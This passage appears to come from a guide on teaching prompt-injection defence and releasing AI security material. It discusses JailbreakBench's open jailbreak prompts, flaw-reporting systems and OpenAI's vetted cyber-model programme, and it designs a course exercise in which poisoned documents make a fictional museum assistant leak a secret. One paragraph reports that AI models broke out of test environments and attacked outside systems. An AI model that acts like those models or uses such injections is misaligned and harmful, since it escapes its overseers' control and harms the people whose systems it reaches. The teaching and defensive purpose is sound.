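Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) made nearly the opposite choice in *JailbreakBench*. They complained that many jailbreak studies were impossible to repeat because the researchers had withheld their prompts or tested commercial models that kept changing. They committed to open prompts for their own benchmark, so researchers who submit an attack upload its prompts along with the replies, the judge's verdicts and the settings.

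Chao and colleagues gave leading AI companies the prompts before publishing them. They argued that publication was justified because the code for most of the attacks was already public, search engines could supply most of the harmful information the prompts asked for, and developers could use the prompts to train safer models.

Their own results weaken the first argument. One attack in the archive succeeded on 78% of the harmful requests against GPT-4, then a current model, and needed about 1,000 queries on average. Anyone with the code could have repeated that search, but a person who downloads the finished prompts doesn't have to. The second argument covers only the benchmark's 100 requests, but some of the archived prompts are templates that a user could try with other requests.

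The third argument is stronger, though a developer who trains on the prompts can no longer use them as a fair test. Openness did help researchers quickly. Within two months, other teams, including Google's Gemini 1.5 team, were using the prompts, the instructions for the judge or the set of requests.

To prevent gaming, even this benchmark forbids people from using its judge while developing the attacks or defences they submit, although anyone can download the judge. Chao and colleagues also reserve the right to check the prompts by hand and flag entries with many false successes. They rely on submitters following the rules, while MLCommons relies more on secrecy.

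A reader of the MLCommons report can design a similar test but can't check the original one. This hurts science more than teaching, since students mainly need to learn how to run their own tests. A course can also publish part of its material and keep the rest private. MLCommons does this with its general safety benchmark, which divides more than 24,000 prompts in each language between a public practice set and a private official test.

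### Reporting a flaw privately

A student who finds a working attack on a real product should report it, but may struggle to find out where. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know which reporting systems existed or which applied to a particular flaw. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues think this confusion is one reason people post jailbreaks on social media instead.

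The forms also vary widely in what they cover. One of OpenAI's has seven fields, while MITRE's form for AI incidents has 53. Google divides prompt attacks into four categories but accepts only three of them through its main reporting programme. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Most have a field for the model's name but not for its version or how the reporter accessed the model, although developers need both to reproduce the problem. Students should record these details even when a form has no field for them.

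Attacks often work on several companies' models, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors. A student who wants to notify every affected company may have to fill in a separate form for each.

FLARE-AI, the researchers' reporting system, is meant to remove that work. Reporters fill in six required fields and answer early questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately. They can download the finished report or have the system send it to the developers, security agencies and databases they choose. If a report involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

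The system doesn't keep a central archive by default. A collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes with security researchers but haven't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

People who report flaws may also worry about legal action or losing their accounts. Majumdar and colleagues recommend standard report forms, rules on what testers may do, and safe harbour, which is protection for people who research flaws in good faith. Teachers can't promise that protection on a company's behalf, but they can tell students not to test other people's products without permission, and name a staff member who will help them report any flaw they find by accident.

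### Stronger tools for vetted defenders

OpenAI's Daybreak programme restricts access to a running service rather than a text. Its models are meant for general security work, so they do far more than a lesson on prompt injection needs. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that normally screen security requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to do advanced security work and to refuse less of it.

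In an internal test, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of requests such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, and 2.0% with Blue access. Blue access therefore adds almost nothing for this kind of work, though the test doesn't cover the code review and incident response that OpenAI recommends it for.

A model that refuses fewer requests isn't necessarily better at security work. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing reports about them, and OpenAI suspects that the Cyber model's reports were sometimes too short.

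OpenAI checks applicants' identities, limits what they may use the models for, requires legal declarations and monitors accounts. Since September 2026, individual users have also needed a physical security key to log in. According to the company's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, a security firm with access can use the models in its work for customers but can't give those customers access.

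In November the company announced a successor, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the limits researchers set. OpenAI's models had earlier broken out of test environments and attacked outside systems, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the training included a simulation of one of these incidents. Checking the user isn't enough if the model itself may exceed its limits, so a course that gives students an agent should also isolate the agent from everything it has no permission to attack.

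### What restriction costs

Whoever runs a vetting programme decides who counts as a defender. In Daybreak, that company also sells the tool and publishes most of the evidence about it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were complaining about refusals before the August expansion. Anthropic was more selective. In May, The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* reported that about 40 organisations had access to Mythos.

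Independent researchers are likely to do badly under such arrangements because they may have no employer to vouch for them. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that some security researchers are leaving American models for open ones, including Chinese ones. If restrictions drive researchers away, the provider loses the chance to monitor their work, and the researchers still have the capability.

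In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026), Jaya Baloo, a senior executive at the security firm Aisle, says the best case for restriction is that capable models let more people carry out sophisticated attacks, and that even imperfect controls make attacks harder and give defenders more time. But she says defenders use the same abilities to judge how serious a flaw is and to repair it. She compares the controls with the 1990s export rules on encryption, which she thinks mainly delayed defenders.

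Restriction may delay attackers only briefly. The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, concludes that companies should make strong models widely available and watch for abuse, since attackers have open models and will avoid monitored services.

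His argument is persuasive about skilled attackers but less so about casual ones, who may use whatever is easiest. A few months can also be valuable if defenders use them to repair software, which only those with access can do.

Restriction also leaves outsiders unable to check some claims. In *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, TechRadar says it couldn't verify the completion rates. It also describes the test requests as routine work such as code analysis, although OpenAI says they involved advanced attacks. Readers with the full set of requests could easily tell which description is accurate.

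A course that restricts material has the same problems on a smaller scale. It should therefore restrict as little as possible, write down who qualifies for access, and have someone outside the teaching team inspect whatever it withholds. Requiring a letter from an employer would exclude independent students, but supervised access to a practice system would let them do the same exercises.

### Eight items for a lesson on poisoned documents

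A lesson for developers on prompt injection through documents can use most of these forms of release. These developers need to make the assistants they build safer, but most will never test someone else's product. The items below are ordered roughly from the cause of the failure to an attack that works today.

| Possible item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Why a model can mistake a document's text for an instruction | Print | Developers need it for every design, and attackers already know it |
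| 2. The failure class, with a method for finding every source that outsiders can write to | Print | It works on systems the course never mentions |
| 3. Repairs, including what each one fails to stop | Print | Students who learn only the strengths will trust a repair too much |
| 4. An outline of the technique: the system retrieves a document, and the model then acts on it | Print in general terms | Each step gives developers a place to test and to intervene |
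| 5. A complete poisoned document for an invented assistant | Confine to the practice system | Students need to see one work, and its target doesn't exist |
| 6. An old attack on a real product, since repaired | Print its history; confine the text to a practice copy | Students learn from running it against the old design, but some systems may still be unpatched |
| 7. A program that writes and scores many poisoned documents | Restrict to supervised students | It is useful for retesting, but works on real targets too |
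| 8. A current recipe against a named product | Omit and report privately | It could harm that product's customers, and the lesson works without it |

Item 4 is the closest call among the published items, because an AI model could help a reader turn the outline into a document. The reason to publish it is that a developer who doesn't know that the search and the action are separate steps may check only one of them. The outline should use a harmless goal and leave out how to make a document rank highly in a particular product's search.

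The program in item 7 is more dangerous than any single document it writes, because it can produce new ones when the old ones fail. The teacher can run it on the course's server, where students choose the settings and see the results but can't change the target or download the code. A student who can program could write something similar, so the restriction mainly protects against people without that skill.

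Professional testers could object to the decision on item 8 because they need experience with current products. They can get that experience in work the product's owner has authorised. A public lesson for developers would also teach the attack to people without that permission.

### A museum that doesn't exist

The practice system is an assistant for an imaginary museum. It answers staff questions about objects on loan, using condition reports that the lenders upload, and it can post notices on the museum's public page. It also has access to a secret, the made-up title of an unannounced exhibition. The attack succeeds if the title appears on the public page, which a simple program can check without a judge.

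The flaw is invented too. The imaginary developer wanted to let the museum's registrar, who keeps its records, leave instructions for the assistant inside a report, and gave those instructions a special reference mark. The assistant never checks who wrote the mark, so a lender who has seen it on an old report can use it to give the assistant instructions. No real product gives this mark any authority, but the underlying mistake of treating an outsider's text as if staff had written it is real.

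The assistant runs on one fixed version of a downloaded model, on a computer with no internet connection and no real data. The "public page" is just a file. Students can read all the settings.

Students first draw a diagram of who can write to each source of text and what the assistant can do after reading it. They then write two condition reports, identical except that one contains an instruction to post the title, and run the assistant on each ten times. They receive the finished document from item 5 only after trying to write their own. Those who are stuck can use it, and everyone can later compare it with their own version.

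The first repair is a filter that blocks the reference mark in lenders' reports. Students exchange documents with a classmate and try to get past the filter. They then remove the rule about the mark and try plain instructions. Some of these will probably still work occasionally, which shows that the special rule made the problem worse but didn't create it. The teacher should check beforehand that some do work, because if the chosen model always ignores plain instructions, students will wrongly conclude that deleting one bad rule is enough.

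The last repair is in the ordinary program around the model. Whenever a lender's report is part of the model's input, the program posts a notice only if a staff member has approved its exact text. Students can confirm this by reading the code, which is much stronger evidence than a series of failed attacks.

Students then retest the assistant with old, new and harmless documents, including a lender's honest request for the museum to display a notice. They also have to write down the risks that remain after the repair. A poisoned report could still make the assistant give staff a false answer, and a busy employee might approve a notice without reading it.

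### The same weakness in another system

The assessment uses an assistant for an imaginary travel company. The assistant reads hotel reviews written by the public and a price list that only staff can edit, and it can issue refund vouchers. There is no secret to steal and no special mark. The outsider is now a reviewer, and the harm is lost money. Students have to find the most serious weakness, test it and repair it, using instructions that don't mention prompt injection.

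| Part of the answer | Marks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Identifies who can write to the assistant's sources and what harm they could cause | 20 |
| Tests the weakness fairly, with matched trials and a stated measure of success | 30 |
| Repairs it so that the teacher's unseen documents fail | 30 |
| Keeps ordinary requests working and states the remaining risk | 20 |

A student who recognises the failure class but can't test or repair it gets at most 20 marks. Copying the museum attack earns nothing, because this assistant gives the reference mark no special authority. A student who turns off vouchers stops the attack but loses marks for breaking the service.

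The teacher should keep the current assessment private and publish it as practice material once a new one is ready. Its imaginary setting makes it safe to release, so the only reason to restrict it is to stop students from preparing an answer to that exact case.

### When to review the lesson

| Time | Check | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Before each course | Run the attack documents and the harmless ones on the exact model students will use | Repair the exercise or go back to the earlier version of the model |
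| After each assessment | Compare marks for the museum and the new system | Change the exercises and write a new assessment |
| Every six months | Open every link in the public text | Remove links that now lead to working attacks |
| Every year | Compare the terms and repairs with current guidance, and reconsider restricted items | Update the text or release more of it |
| Immediately | Someone finds that course material works on a real product | Stop distributing it and tell the developer |

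An item can move from restricted to public at the yearly review, but not back, because readers may have kept copies. When the teacher is unsure about an item, it makes sense to put it in the practice system first and publish it later if it proves harmless and useful.

The clearest sign of trouble is that students do much better on the museum's assistant than on the travel company's. If 90% can attack the first but only 30% find the weakness in the second, they have probably learned the example rather than the general method. They may paste in the museum's reference mark, or look for a secret that the travel company doesn't have. The teacher could add a second practice system and have students compare it with the museum's before they attack it.

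Other students will be able to define indirect prompt injection and place it on the OWASP list, but when they face a running assistant, they won't know what to vary, what to count or what to compare the result with. They need less lecturing and more time with the practice system, perhaps starting with a badly designed test to correct.

A third group may do well on attacks but badly on repairs, building filters that block every unusual review or leaving assistants unable to do their job. The teacher should then look at how the course divides its time between the two. If students spend three hours getting the exhibition title onto the public page and 20 minutes preventing it, they will reasonably conclude that the lesson was mainly about the attack.
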